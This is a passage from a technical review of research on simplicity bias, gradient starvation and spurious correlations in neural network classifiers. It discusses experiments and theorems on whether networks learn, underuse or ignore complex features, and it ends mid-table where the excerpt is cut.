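That last step requires x₁ to predict the label correctly in every sample. If x₁ were zero in a tenth of the samples, those samples would still have nonzero loss after 4/η steps and would keep changing the other weights. The theorem does not cover what would happen next, so the claim that networks use only the simplest feature needs other evidence when that feature is present in only some samples.

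### When the simple feature is missing from a tenth of the samples

Shah and colleagues tested this situation with a dataset that has one linear feature and 49 seven-slab features. In 10% of samples, they replaced the linear feature with a random number between −0.1 and 0.1, which carries no information about the label. The linear feature alone then allows at most 95% accuracy, while any single seven-slab feature allows 100%.

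They trained six fully connected networks, each with one or two layers of 100 to 300 units, on 40,000 samples. For each network, they tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), allowed up to 10 million updates, and kept the version with the best validation accuracy.

| Units per layer, layers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test accuracy with the linear feature randomised |
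|---|---|---|---|
| 100, one | 98.4% | 94.0% | 49.8% |
| 200, one | 99.8% | 94.9% | 49.8% |
| 300, one | 99.5% | 94.8% | 49.7% |
| 100, two | 99.9% | 94.5% | 49.8% |
| 200, two | 99.7% | 94.6% | 49.7% |
| 300, two | 99.8% | 94.7% | 49.8% |

No network trained with the linear feature was more accurate on new data than that feature alone allows, although the networks reached about 100% when trained on seven-slab features without it. The networks trained with the linear feature also scored slightly under 50% in the last column, where a network that used a slab feature whenever the linear one was missing would score about 55%, like the switching network in the earlier example.

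The gap between training and test accuracy shows that the networks memorised training samples that lack the linear feature. Guessing on these samples, of which there are about 4,000, would give 95% training accuracy, but the networks reached between 98.4% and 99.9%. If all their remaining errors were on these samples, they fitted between 84% and 99% of them. On new samples without the feature, they were right only about half the time. The memorisation also slightly reduced accuracy on other samples, since a test accuracy below 95% implies some errors where the linear feature was clear.

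The networks must have used the 49 slab coordinates to memorise individual training samples, without learning the bands that would have classified all of them. When the 4,000 samples are sorted by their value on the linear coordinate, the label changes about 2,000 times. The output of a network with one layer of 100 units has at most 101 straight pieces along a single coordinate, so the network could not fit 84% of these labels from the linear coordinate alone. These networks therefore ignore the complex features when they classify new samples, but not when they fit the training set.

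Shah and colleagues also mention that with stronger weight decay, the networks could no longer memorise, and their accuracy stayed at 95% on both the training and the test data. This supports their case, because the networks left the remaining 5% misclassified instead of learning a slab. However, strong weight decay may also make slabs harder to learn, and the run in which a network learned slabs without the linear feature used weaker weight decay.

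A more serious weakness is the amount of data. The networks that learned the slabs had 40,000 samples. Once a network has fitted the linear feature, only about 4,000 samples still push it towards learning anything else. Shah and colleagues report that 6,000 samples were enough for a wider network to learn seven-slab features in another experiment, which used 20 features instead of 50. It is quite possible that 4,000 samples were too few here, even for networks with no bias towards simple features. Training the same networks on 4,000 samples with only the slabs would distinguish a simplicity bias from a lack of data.

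The networks were also small, and the data was synthetic. One NeurIPS reviewer was surprised that fully connected networks would fail to use the other features and asked for more discussion of the result. The networks trained on MNIST-CIFAR were much larger, but every image in that dataset contained a digit.

### Ensembles and adversarial training

Averaging the predictions of separately trained networks could improve accuracy if the networks relied on different features. Shah and colleagues tested such ensembles on a version of the data in which half of the samples lacked the linear feature. Each network had a test accuracy of about 75%, as expected from a network that uses the linear feature when it is present and guesses otherwise. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks also scored 75%, because all the networks failed on samples without the linear feature.

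On data with only five-slab features, which are equally simple, different networks did rely on different features. Ensembles of five networks raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and ensembles of ten by about 20. Averaging therefore helps when networks learn different features by chance, but not when they all learn the same one. Shah and colleagues deliberately chose training sets small enough for the networks to overfit, so a shortage of data may again have contributed to the failure on the first dataset.

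Adversarial training directly rewards a network for using more features. At each step, the experimenter perturbs the training inputs in the way that most increases the loss, up to a fixed size. Shah and colleagues built a dataset with ten five-slab features and ten seven-slab features, in which a network could withstand perturbations up to size 0.30 with the simpler features alone and up to 0.62 with all twenty. Networks with 1,000 units per layer learned to resist perturbations of up to 0.25 by combining several five-slab features. When perturbations larger than 0.30 made the seven-slab features necessary, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%. Shah and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in optimisation. Adversarial training therefore did not make these networks learn complex features, but the result gives little evidence about which features they would use if the training had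 worked.

On MNIST-CIFAR, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from about 0% to between 98% and 99%. According to the paper, the networks still relied only on the digit, but using the photographs as well could have raised that accuracy very little.

### Gradient starvation

The usual explanation for why a network stops at the simple feature is that, once this feature fits a sample, the sample has little influence on further learning. Write m = y f(x) for the margin and L for the cross-entropy loss. The push on any weight w from one sample is

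−∂L/∂w = [1/(1 + e^m)] × ∂m/∂w.

The factor in brackets, which is the network's probability for the wrong label, is the same for every weight. If the simple feature raises the margin from 0 to 5, the factor falls from 0.5 to 0.0067. The sample's gradient on the weights for the complex feature is then 75 times smaller, even though the network hasn't learned anything about that feature yet.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They describe how frequent features prevent a network from learning rarer, equally informative ones. In a simplified network, they show that the time needed to reach a given confidence is inversely proportional to the product of an input's frequency and its size. By frequency alone, a core feature that appears in every sample should have a slight advantage over a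 spurious feature that appears in 90% of them. The spurious feature can therefore starve the core one only if it is considerably easier to learn.

A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Let z_c be the log-odds that the complex feature contributes to the correct label and z_s the log-odds from the simple feature, so that m = z_s + z_c. Suppose that the simple feature responds 99 times as strongly to the same push:

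dz_c/dt = 1/(1 + e^m) and dz_s/dt = 99/(1 + e^m).

Without the simple feature, the solution satisfies m + e^m = 1 + t, and the complex feature reaches log-odds of 5 at t ≈ 152. With both features, the solution satisfies m + e^m = 1 + 100t. At t = 152 the total log-odds are about 9.6, but the complex feature contributes only a hundredth of that, or about 0.10.

If a tenth of the samples lack the simple feature, only the complex feature fits them, so their gradients keep strengthening it, and z_c rises to about 2.6 by the same time. Starvation by the simple feature therefore delays learning of the complex feature in this case but doesn't prevent it. But if the network can also memorise these samples, and the details unique to each one raise its log-odds 99 times as fast as the complex feature does, their gradients soon become negligible too, and z_c reaches only about 0.17.

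| Training data | z_c at t = 152 |
|---|---|
| Complex feature only | 5.0 |
| Simple feature in every sample | 0.10 |
| Simple feature missing from 10%, no memorisation | 2.6 |
| Simple feature missing from 10%, those samples memorised | 0.17 |

Log-odds of 0.17 would give the right label on a new sample if nothing else affected the score. But in a real network, the weights that memorised other samples would also add random amounts to the score, which could easily outweigh 0.17. This would explain Shah and colleagues' results, where the networks fitted most of the training samples that lacked the simple feature but did no better than chance on new ones. A slab feature is also slower to learn than the complex feature in this calculation, because the gradients from different samples nearly cancel at first.

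Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) demonstrate the effect in *Gradient Starvation* with points in a plane. They trained a network with 500 hidden units on two classes that curve around each other. At first, no straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a nearly vertical line could separate the classes with a small gap. The network now used only the horizontal position. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

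The second arrangement is strong evidence that a simple feature can suppress a complex one when it fits every sample. The first arrangement is evidence against the extreme view, because the network learned a second feature when the first feature left some points misclassified. The vertical position was presumably much easier to learn than Shah and colleagues' seven-slab features.

Pezeshki and colleagues also prove a general result for linearised networks, an approximation that suits very wide networks whose weights hardly move during training. They define a feature as one of the independent directions in which the training samples can change the network's output, and its strength s as the size of that change. If z₂* is the trained network's response to the weaker of two features that overlap in the samples, then

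dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0,

so strengthening the first feature reduces the final response to the second. The proof assumes cross-entropy loss with weight decay and a small overlap. These mathematical directions need not match features such as colour or shape, and a linearised network can't develop new internal features, so the theorem supports the mechanism more than it supports any prediction about photographs.

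### Whether the loss function is to blame

Another NeurIPS reviewer suggested that the cross-entropy loss, not gradient descent, might cause simplicity bias. They cited work by Jacobsen and colleagues in which a modified loss led networks to learn more than the simplest solution.

Pezeshki and colleagues' proposed remedy gives this objection some support. They replace weight decay with a penalty on the network's squared outputs,

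(μ/2) Σ f(x)²,

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. This makes very large outputs costly, which holds back the strongest feature and leaves more for the others to do. On the separable points in the plane, the same network then learned the curved boundary. They call the method spectral decoupling, because in the linearised theory it removes the interaction between features during training.

Shah and colleagues' theorem uses the hinge loss, so cross-entropy can't be the whole explanation. Under the hinge loss, the gradient with respect to a sample's margin stays constant until the margin reaches 1, then drops to zero. Tachet des Combes and colleagues found that a network learns a classification task much faster with this loss than with cross-entropy. But if the simple feature brings every sample to a margin of 1 before the network has started to learn the complex feature, no gradient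 remains for learning the complex one. The choice of loss can change how much a network learns after fitting the simple feature, but starvation can occur under any loss whose gradient vanishes on samples the network already classifies with enough confidence.

### Later theory

In 2023, Morwani and colleagues extended the theory beyond Shah and colleagues' dataset. They defined simplicity bias as a network's output depending on only a few directions in its input. They proved that when one direction separates the classes linearly, a network with one hidden layer depends mainly on that direction, however many complex features are available. They also found that networks trained on real photographs, including Waterbirds, depended on few directions. Those directions may combine several features, so this finding supports the view that networks use only the simplest feature less strongly than the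 theorem does. The theorem, however, again concerns a simple feature that predicts the class of every training sample.

In 2024, Tsoy and Konstantinov dropped the requirement of linear separability. They proved that in networks with one hidden layer and small initial weights, the hidden units line up early in training with a few directions that do not depend on the number of units. This partly answers the objection that only small networks behave this way, since adding units would not by itself add features at that stage. They also showed that on data with an XOR-like pattern, the bias towards simple features grows stronger later in training.

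*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a simple feature that is sometimes wrong. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is y = −x₁x₂, so it is +1 when the first two numbers differ. This is the "exclusive or" (XOR) function, and neither number alone predicts the label. The third number, x₃, equals the label except in a share λ of samples, and the remaining numbers are random. The spurious feature, x₃, is therefore linear, while the core feature, the XOR, is more complex.

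They train both layers of a network with one hidden layer, using cross-entropy loss and new samples at every step. Because no sample appears twice, the network can't reduce its loss by memorising the conflicting ones. Earlier work had shown that such a network learns the XOR on its own from a number of samples only slightly larger than d. With x₃ present, LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that after a comparable number of samples (or, in some versions of the result, many more),

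accuracy on agreeing samples ≥ 1 − d^(−C) and accuracy on conflicting samples ≤ d^(−C),

where C is a positive constant. As d grows, the first accuracy tends to 1 and the second to 0. An accuracy of 0 on conflicting samples means that the network follows x₃ even where it is wrong.

The proof divides training into phases. In a very short first phase, each hidden unit's weight on x₃ takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. In the next phase, the weight on x₃ grows by a roughly constant factor at each step. The XOR weights can grow by a similar factor, but they start out smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, x₃ determines nearly every prediction.

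The last phase takes up most of the training. If w is a unit's weight on x₃ and γ is the average margin that x₃ provides, the change in w at each step is roughly proportional to

w × (1 − λ − 1/(1 + e^(−γ))).

As the margin on agreeing samples increases, w grows more slowly. The main term for the growth of the XOR weights contains the factor e^(−γ), so it also shrinks, which is another form of gradient starvation.

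The proof works only if conflicting samples become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs d grows (λ ≪ 1/log d). According to the expression for w, w stops growing when γ reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ). This is the same limit as in the earlier example of stars with the wrong colour, where it was ln 19 at λ = 0.05. The proof needs γ to reach about ln ln d, which is possible only under this condition on λ. The theorem therefore doesn't apply if the share of conflicting samples stays fixed, say at 5%, as the number of inputs grows.

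For a constant λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the XOR. In simulations with d = 100 and a large enough λ, the weights on x₃ rose and then fell, and several units began to learn the XOR at around step 500. The hidden units split into one group that used x₃ and another that used the XOR. The network could then classify both agreeing and conflicting samples correctly, although it retained the spurious feature.

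They also analyse an idealised unit whose weight on x₃ has already reached its limit. With γ* = ln((1 − λ)/λ), its XOR weight grows at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ)γ*

and overtakes the weight on x₃ after a time of ln(√γ*/w₀)/R, where w₀ is the XOR weight at the start. With w₀ = 0.01 and the learning rate of 0.05 from the simulations, this formula gives the following delays.

| Conflicting samples | Steps until the XOR weight overtakes |
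|---|---|
| 10% | about 250 |
| 1% | about 1,200 |
| 0.1% | about 8,100 |

The formula ignores interactions between units, so the numbers are rough. But in this idealised case, rarer conflicting samples only delay learning the XOR. With a fixed training set, a long delay could matter more, because the network would see the same conflicting samples many times and might memorise them before learning the XOR.

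## The case that networks learn the other features but underuse them

A network's last hidden layer may hold a feature that the final layer gives too little weight, so the network's outputs can't show that it has failed to learn the feature. If the final layer is the problem, refitting it should be enough to repair the network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that this often works in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*.

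### Last-layer retraining

The earlier layers of a network turn an image x into a list of activations e(x), and the final layer computes a weighted sum of these for each class. Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the usual way on data with the spurious correlation.
2. Freeze the earlier layers, discard the final one, and compute e(x) for a small set of held-out samples in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common.
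3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from e(x), and use it as the new final layer.

The new layer can only reweight activations the network already computes. The earlier example network, f = 0.3c + 0.7s, gets every conflicting sample wrong. In balanced data, s carries no information about the label, so the regression puts its weight on c. Accuracy on conflicting samples then rises from 0% to 100%. If the hidden layer held only s, retraining would do no better than chance. A gain on new samples therefore means the frozen activations already contained information about the core feature.

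Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining works much better on held-out samples than on the original training images. A likely reason is that the network has memorised the few training images with the wrong background. Its activations would then already separate those images by label, so the regression could fit them without shifting much weight to the bird's features.

Their first experiment used Waterbirds, which combines photographs of birds with photographs of land or water. In the standard training set, 240 of the 4,795 images (5%) have the wrong background. They took ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and trained them on versions of Waterbirds with weaker and stronger correlations between bird and background. They then tested the networks, without retraining, on ordinary images and on birds against plain grey.

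| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row could have fitted its training data using the background alone. But it recognised birds on grey almost as well as the network trained on grey, so it must have given the bird some weight. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the networks' class scores were close to the sum of a background score and a bird score, as in the additive example network.

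The last row shows that unfamiliar backgrounds also cause errors. The network in that row could not have learned to link backgrounds with labels, yet it scored only 75.2% on ordinary images. Low worst-group accuracy alone therefore does not prove that a network learned a spurious correlation.

Later in 2022, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues applied last-layer retraining to six datasets in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. Besides Waterbirds, they used celebrity photographs (classified by hair colour, which correlates with gender), satellite images (classified by land use, which correlates with region), chest X-rays, and two text datasets. The X-ray task is to detect a collapsed lung. Most of the positive images, but not all, show a chest drain that doctors inserted as treatment, so the drain is a partly present feature much like the lesion charts.

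On Waterbirds, retraining the final layer of an ordinarily trained network raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%. Group DRO, a training method that uses group labels to minimise the loss on the worst group, reached 90.6% without retraining and 90% with it. Across all six datasets, no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once both had a retrained final layer. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the specialised methods mostly weight features better and do not learn better ones.

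### Where the core feature came from

Retraining shows that the activations contained the information, but that information could have come from pretraining rather than the original training. All the networks in these two sets of experiments started from pretrained weights, and Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of pretraining greatly affected accuracy after retraining. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, point out that the core feature is often highly decodable from pretrained networks at the start of training, whereas networks trained on Waterbirds from random weights fail to learn it.

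The Waterbirds results therefore show that training on a spurious correlation leaves pretrained bird features largely intact, and even gives them some weight. They don't show that such training would create those features. The failure of training from random weights doesn't show that the spurious correlation prevents the network from learning them, because fewer than 5,000 images may be too few to learn to recognise birds even without a misleading background.

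Last-layer retraining could also succeed because the linear layer learns the feature from the retraining data, even if the rest of the network never learned it. A linear layer can't compute a new nonlinear feature on its own, but it can often build one by combining random activations. For example, the XOR label depends only on the product of two inputs, each +1 or −1. A hidden unit with random weights computes max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). With two dozen such units, a linear layer can almost always compute the product exactly, so last-layer retraining would reach 100% accuracy on a network that had never been trained. The number of random units needed grows steeply when the feature combines many inputs or when there are many irrelevant ones, so this works much less well in those cases.

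As with probes, the right baseline is a network that has not been trained on the task, with either random or pretrained weights. The more complex the core feature is, the less information about it such a network is likely to provide.

The same caution applies to a more ambitious claim in *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024), that a fully trained network contains a smaller network that uses only core features. Le and colleagues freeze the weights and learn a mask that keeps some of them and deletes the rest. Without using labels for the spurious feature, their loss breaks up clusters of activations that seem to come from it. On Waterbirds, celebrity photographs and skin lesions, this method had better worst-group accuracy than others that need no such labels. But choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of training, with far more freedom than refitting one layer,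 so learning the mask may have created the smaller network instead of finding it.

### Networks trained from scratch

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks without pretraining, on MNIST-CIFAR and two similar datasets. In all three, the spurious feature is the handwritten 0 or 1 on top. The core feature below it is a car or a truck in MNIST-CIFAR, a 7 or a 9 in the second dataset, and a coat or a dress in the third. The digit on top agreed with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

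At 100% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 0%, which agrees with Shah and colleagues' finding that the digit alone determines the output. Yet a logistic regression on the last layer's activations still separated 7s from 9s and coats from dresses with high accuracy, though not cars from trucks. At 99% and 95%, the regression classified the core feature in all three datasets almost as accurately as a network trained on the bottom half alone.

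The results at 100% are especially informative because the digit on top predicts the label of every training image, so a network can fit the data without a second feature. Results on the first two datasets support the view that networks learn such features anyway, but those on cars and trucks count against it. However, 7s and 9s are fairly easy to tell apart, as are coats and dresses, so even an untrained network's activations might partly separate them. Kirichenko and colleagues ran an additional baseline and concluded that the trained networks' representation of the core feature was more than trivial.

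The results at 99% are surprising next to those of Shah and colleagues, whose networks learned nothing that generalized from about 4,000 samples without a linear feature. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 training images of cars and trucks, so at most about 100 images in this dataset conflicted with the digit. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, since one uses conflicting photographs and convolutional networks, and the other uses uninformative synthetic samples and fully connected networks. But the results at 99% show that exclusive reliance isn't inevitable once the simple feature is imperfect.

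Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the networks on images with the top half replaced by black. This measures accuracy without the simple feature, but an all-black half resembles a 1 more than a 0, because a 1 has fewer white pixels. The black half may therefore still bias the network toward one class, which is a reason to measure decodability as well.

However, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) showed in *What shapes feature representations?* that decodability can fall during training. They trained networks on synthetic inputs with one easy and one difficult feature and varied how often each predicted the label. When the easy feature was more predictive, it suppressed the difficult one in the activations as well as in the output. A decoder with a hidden layer of 64 units did only slightly better than a linear one, so the difficult feature was not just encoded in a form that a linear classifier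 couldn't read.

In another of their experiments, the easy feature predicted the label 65% of the time and the difficult one 90%. A linear classifier could decode the easy feature from the untrained network with about 75% accuracy, but the difficult one only at chance. During training, the network learned the easy feature first, then partly lost it as it learned the difficult one, but the difficult feature's decodability and use both stayed below 80%. An easy feature can therefore limit how well a network learns and uses a more predictive one, even if the network eventually moves towards the better feature.

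Kirichenko and colleagues accept that networks can suppress a predictive feature on specially constructed data. But they argue that in many practical cases networks represent the core feature well, if the spurious feature's correlation with the label is below 100% or the core feature isn't much more complex than the spurious one.

### Boolean features with adjustable complexity

Qiu and colleagues tested both conditions with features whose complexity they could set exactly. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s. The core feature depends on one part of the list and always gives the label. The spurious feature depends on another part and disagrees with the label in a share λ of samples. In one version, both features are parities, meaning the product of d entries. In the other, both are staircases, meaning the sign of

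x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂⋯x_d.

Staircases and parities both become more complex as d grows, but parities become hard to learn much faster because they lack the intermediate steps that let a network learn a staircase one term at a time. In the main parity experiment, the spurious feature is the product of 4 entries and the core feature is the product of 10. The network has one hidden layer of 100 units and trains on new samples at every step, so it can't memorise them.

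The network took longer to learn the core feature when the spurious feature was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. Even a spurious feature nearly as complex as the core one caused a delay. The strength of the correlation had little effect on training time until the spurious feature agreed with the label in about 80% of samples, after which training time rose sharply. But with unlimited data, the network learned the core feature perfectly even when the spurious feature disagreed with the label in only 1% of samples. On a fixed set of 20,000 samples, many of the parity runs ended with the core feature poorly learned.

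The earlier arithmetic for stars of the wrong colour explains much of the delay. Once the network has fitted the spurious feature, the average push towards the core feature is 2λ(1 − λ), compared with 1/2 at the start of training if there is no spurious correlation. The spurious feature thus multiplies the core feature's growth rate by 4λ(1 − λ), which is 0.36 when 10% of samples conflict and 0.04 when 1% do. The network fits a simpler spurious feature sooner, so the core feature spends more of its training growing at the slower rate.

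Almost all the hidden units that learned the spurious feature kept representing it, while others gradually learned the core feature, much as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations. For image networks, Qiu and colleagues refitted the last layer twice, once to predict each feature, and looked for units with large weights. On Waterbirds, 135 units had large weights for the bird and 72 for the background, with only 6 in both groups.

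Last-layer retraining depends on this separation. As *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) notes, the method relies on the claim that ordinary training learns features well and independently of one another. If every unit mixed bird and background in the same proportion, no final layer could separate them.

The network did not forget the spurious feature once it had learned the core one. When the correlation was strong, the spurious feature stayed decodable and its weights stayed large, even with regularisation. When it agreed with the label in only about 60% of samples, its weights shrank. Qiu and colleagues explain this with an idealised network in which the core feature contributes log-odds of γ_c to the correct label and the spurious feature adds or subtracts γ_s. Its average loss is proportional to

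(1 − λ) ln(1 + e^(−γ_c − γ_s)) + λ ln(1 + e^(−γ_c + γ_s)).

If the core feature contributes nothing, the best γ_s is ln((1 − λ)/λ), the same limit as for the stars with the wrong colour. Qiu and colleagues write that the best γ_s would fall to zero as γ_c grows without limit, but that doesn't follow from the formula. For large γ_c, the loss is approximately

e^(−γ_c) × [(1 − λ)e^(−γ_s) + λe^(γ_s)],

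which is lowest when γ_s is half of ln((1 − λ)/λ).

| Conflicting samples | Best γ_s before the core feature is learned | Best γ_s once the core feature is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| 5% | 2.94 | 1.47 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 2.30 |

In this idealised network, then, the loss is lowest when half of the spurious feature's influence remains, however well the network has learned the core feature. The factor e^(−γ_c) also makes the gradient very small, so the other half may take a long time to disappear. If γ_c is 5, the remaining influence changes no predictions, but it could change one on a sample where the core feature is faint or ambiguous.

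Last-layer retraining removes this leftover influence. In the parity network, the average final-layer weight on core units was 1.6 times that on spurious units before retraining and 57 times afterwards. For staircases, the ratio rose from 1.8 to 17. Refitting the last layer on the original correlated data also raised the parity ratio, but only to 3.6. This suggests that some of the spurious weight is left over from early in training, when the network had no core feature to use.

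These experiments are the best evidence that ordinary training can itself produce a core feature the network underuses. The networks had no pretraining, and a linear layer very probably could not compute a product of ten entries from a hundred random units.

Retraining recovers less when both features are hard to learn. Qiu and colleagues built images in which the core feature was cat or dog, the spurious feature was car or truck, and the two conflicted in 5% of samples. When the results are converted to accuracy on balanced test data, a network trained with the correlation reached 69%, and retraining raised this to 78%. A network trained without the correlation reached about 85%. Retraining therefore closed only about half of the gap, and the rest presumably came from a poorer representation of cats and dogs.

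### When the simple feature only narrows the label

Du (2023) provides the main counter-evidence in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*. In Du's experiments, as in the example with red and green digits, the simple feature only narrows down the possible labels. Du calls this design imbalanced label coupling.

Each training image joins a handwritten digit to a CIFAR photograph of an automobile, a truck, a cat or a dog. The photograph alone determines which of the four labels is correct. But the digit 1 appears only with automobiles and cats, while trucks and dogs come with a different digit. The network can therefore fit the data by using the digit and distinguishing vehicles from animals, without having to distinguish automobiles from trucks or cats from dogs. In the test set, every digit appears with every kind of photograph.

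The trained network behaved like a decision tree, using the digit to narrow the label to two classes and the photograph to select between them. It labelled 99.73% of the test images with the digit 1 as automobile or cat. When the photograph beside the 1 showed a dog, it labelled the image as cat 99.00% of the time.

Du measures this behaviour with two scores. For each true class y, let A_y be the share of test images that receive the most common label among those that the digit allows, and let k be the number of labels it allows. The average hierarchical classification accuracy (AHCA) is the mean over all classes of

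(A_y − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

so random guessing among the allowed labels gives 0 and a perfectly consistent choice gives 1. The prediction consistency score (PCS) is the share of images in each class that receive their true label, averaged over the classes.

The network had an AHCA of 93.65% and a PCS of 49.35%. A perfect decision tree would have a PCS of 50%, because the digit allows the true label in half of the test images and rules it out in the other half. When Du reversed the roles, so that the digit determined the label and the photograph only narrowed it, the AHCA was 0.93% and the PCS was 99.24%. Du concludes that the network in this reversed setup used the digit and largely ignored the photograph. Both patterns also appeared when the complex feature was a digit and the simple feature was a white patch in one corner of a black square.

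Du then retrained the last layer on data in which the digit no longer predicted the label. "Semantic accuracy" in the table counts any vehicle label as correct for a vehicle and any animal label as correct for an animal.

| Network | Accuracy | Semantic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the digit | 49.24% | 96.83% |
| Same network, last layer retrained | 68.12% | 97.55% |
| Trained on photographs alone | 87.75% | 98.30% |

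The AHCA and the first semantic accuracy are the same result. Each digit allows one vehicle and one animal, so choosing consistently between them means telling vehicles from animals. An AHCA of 93.65% therefore corresponds to an average A_y of 96.8%.

Accuracy divided by semantic accuracy measures how often each network makes the finer distinction correctly once it has the broad category right. This ratio is 51% before retraining, 70% after, and 89% for the network trained on photographs alone, with chance at 50%. Retraining recovered about half of what the network could have learned about automobiles versus trucks and cats versus dogs. The network may not have learned even that half specifically to make these distinctions, because features that separate vehicles from animals probably carry some information about the kind of vehicle or animal.

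This is hard to reconcile with the view that networks generally learn every useful feature and only weight them badly. The network learned very well the distinction it couldn't make from the digit, but only partly learned the ones it could. Du suggests that the intermediate layers may have lost the missing information. The information could also have remained in an earlier layer, where last-layer retraining can't reach it, or the retraining set may have been too small for retraining to use everything in the activations.

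Du's result agrees with the exception that Kirichenko and colleagues found at 100%, which also involved handwritten digits and photographs of vehicles. It doesn't contradict their findings at 95% and 99%, because no training image in Du's data has a digit associated with the wrong label. Du cautions that such extreme tree-like behaviour may be hard to observe outside synthetic data.

### Training without the strongest directions

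The doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) describes a way to find networks that attend to the CIFAR photographs in MNIST-CIFAR. The method treats the top-ranked components of a trained network's weights as its most important features, blocks them, and trains new networks without them. The result therefore doesn't show that the original network was already using the photographs.

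The components come from the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part responds to one direction in the layer's input, and its singular value gives its strength. Yunis trained a four-layer fully connected network, kept the three strongest input directions from every weight matrix except the last, and discarded the weights. Yunis then trained a new network from random weights, and at every step removed any part of its weights and gradients that lay along those directions. Yunis repeated this for up to 50 rounds, blocking three more directions per matrix each time.

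To measure reliance, Yunis swapped one half of each test image for the corresponding half from the other class. In the early rounds, swapping the digit caused errors on nearly 100% of images, and swapping the photograph made no difference. This is the exclusive reliance on the digit that Shah and colleagues reported. In later rounds, swapping the photograph caused errors on more than 60% of images, but the error rate on unaltered test images also rose. The first network's two strongest first-layer directions were digit detectors. Later networks relied on finer and finer details of the digits, and then on the photographs once little else in the digits was available.

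The thesis therefore confirms the finding of exclusive reliance for ordinary training, and shows that a new network can learn from the photographs when it can't use the digits. The method did not work well on larger networks. Yunis trained ensembles of ResNet-18 networks on part of ImageNet and measured how accurately a linear classifier on their activations labeled CIFAR-100 photographs. Ensembles built by blocking directions scored 30.4%, compared with 29.8% for ensembles that differed only in their random starting weights.

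One measurement in the thesis bears on underuse. Yunis fitted a linear probe to the middle layers of groups of five networks to tell cars from trucks. The probe was 65.1% accurate for networks from early rounds and 69.3% accurate for networks from late ones. Yunis calls the difference significant, but the stated uncertainty on the second figure is 3.9 points, almost as large as the 4.2-point difference. The 65.1% is more interesting because it suggests that networks whose outputs ignored the photographs still carried some information about them. But Yunis warns that the probe was nearly as large as the original network, which probably raised both figures. Running the same probe on untrained networks would show how much of the 65.1% came from training.

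## The case that networks learn only as many features as the data require

In Du's experiments, the networks learned the distinction that the digit did not determine and only partly learned the distinctions that it did, as expected if networks learn only as many features as they need to fit the training data. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) develops a theory of this kind to explain why averaging the outputs of several networks usually raises accuracy, even when the networks share an architecture and a training set and differ only in their random starting weights. Allen-Zhu and Li propose that each network learns a different selection of the available features, so the average draws on more features than any one network does.

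### Two features per class, each sometimes missing

One can recognise a car by its wheels, windows or headlights. Most photographs show all three, but one taken from the front may hide the wheels. Allen-Zhu and Li call each such feature a view. A multi-view sample contains all the features of its class, and a single-view sample lacks some of them.

In the main example, class 1 has the features v₁ and v₂, and class 2 has v₃ and v₄. Both features of the correct class appear in 80% of samples, only the first in 10%, and only the second in the other 10%. Every sample also contains one feature of the other class at a tenth of full strength, much as a headlight can look a little like a cat's eye. Each feature therefore has a presence rate of 0.9 within its class, and every sample has at least one feature of its own class. A network that learned all four features could classify every sample correctly.

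According to Allen-Zhu and Li, training has two phases. The network first learns one feature of each class, say v₁ and v₃, which is enough to fit 90% of the samples. Those samples then have almost no influence on further learning, which is another case of gradient starvation. In the second phase, the network memorises the remaining 10% through the noise in each sample, because too few samples are left for it to learn another feature. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training data and 90% on new data.

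The 90% figure comes from counting every new sample without a learned feature as an error. With only two classes, the network should do slightly better. If the faint trace in such a sample is v₃, the network wrongly chooses class 2, but if it is v₄, the network recognises nothing, guesses, and is right half the time. That would make the accuracy about 92.5%. With many classes, a guess is almost never right, so the error rate is close to the share of samples that lack a learned feature.

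### What the theorems state

A sample is single-view with probability μ, which is 0.2 in the example. Each of the two features is missing from half of the single-view samples, so a network that learns only one feature per class should have an error of about μ/2.

The theorems also cover distillation, which trains a network (the student) to match the output probabilities of a trained one (the teacher) on the same training data. These probabilities are called soft labels, while hard labels name only the correct class. In self-distillation, the teacher is a single network with the same architecture as the student.

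| Training | Error on new data | At μ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, hard labels | between 0.49μ and 0.51μ | about 10% |
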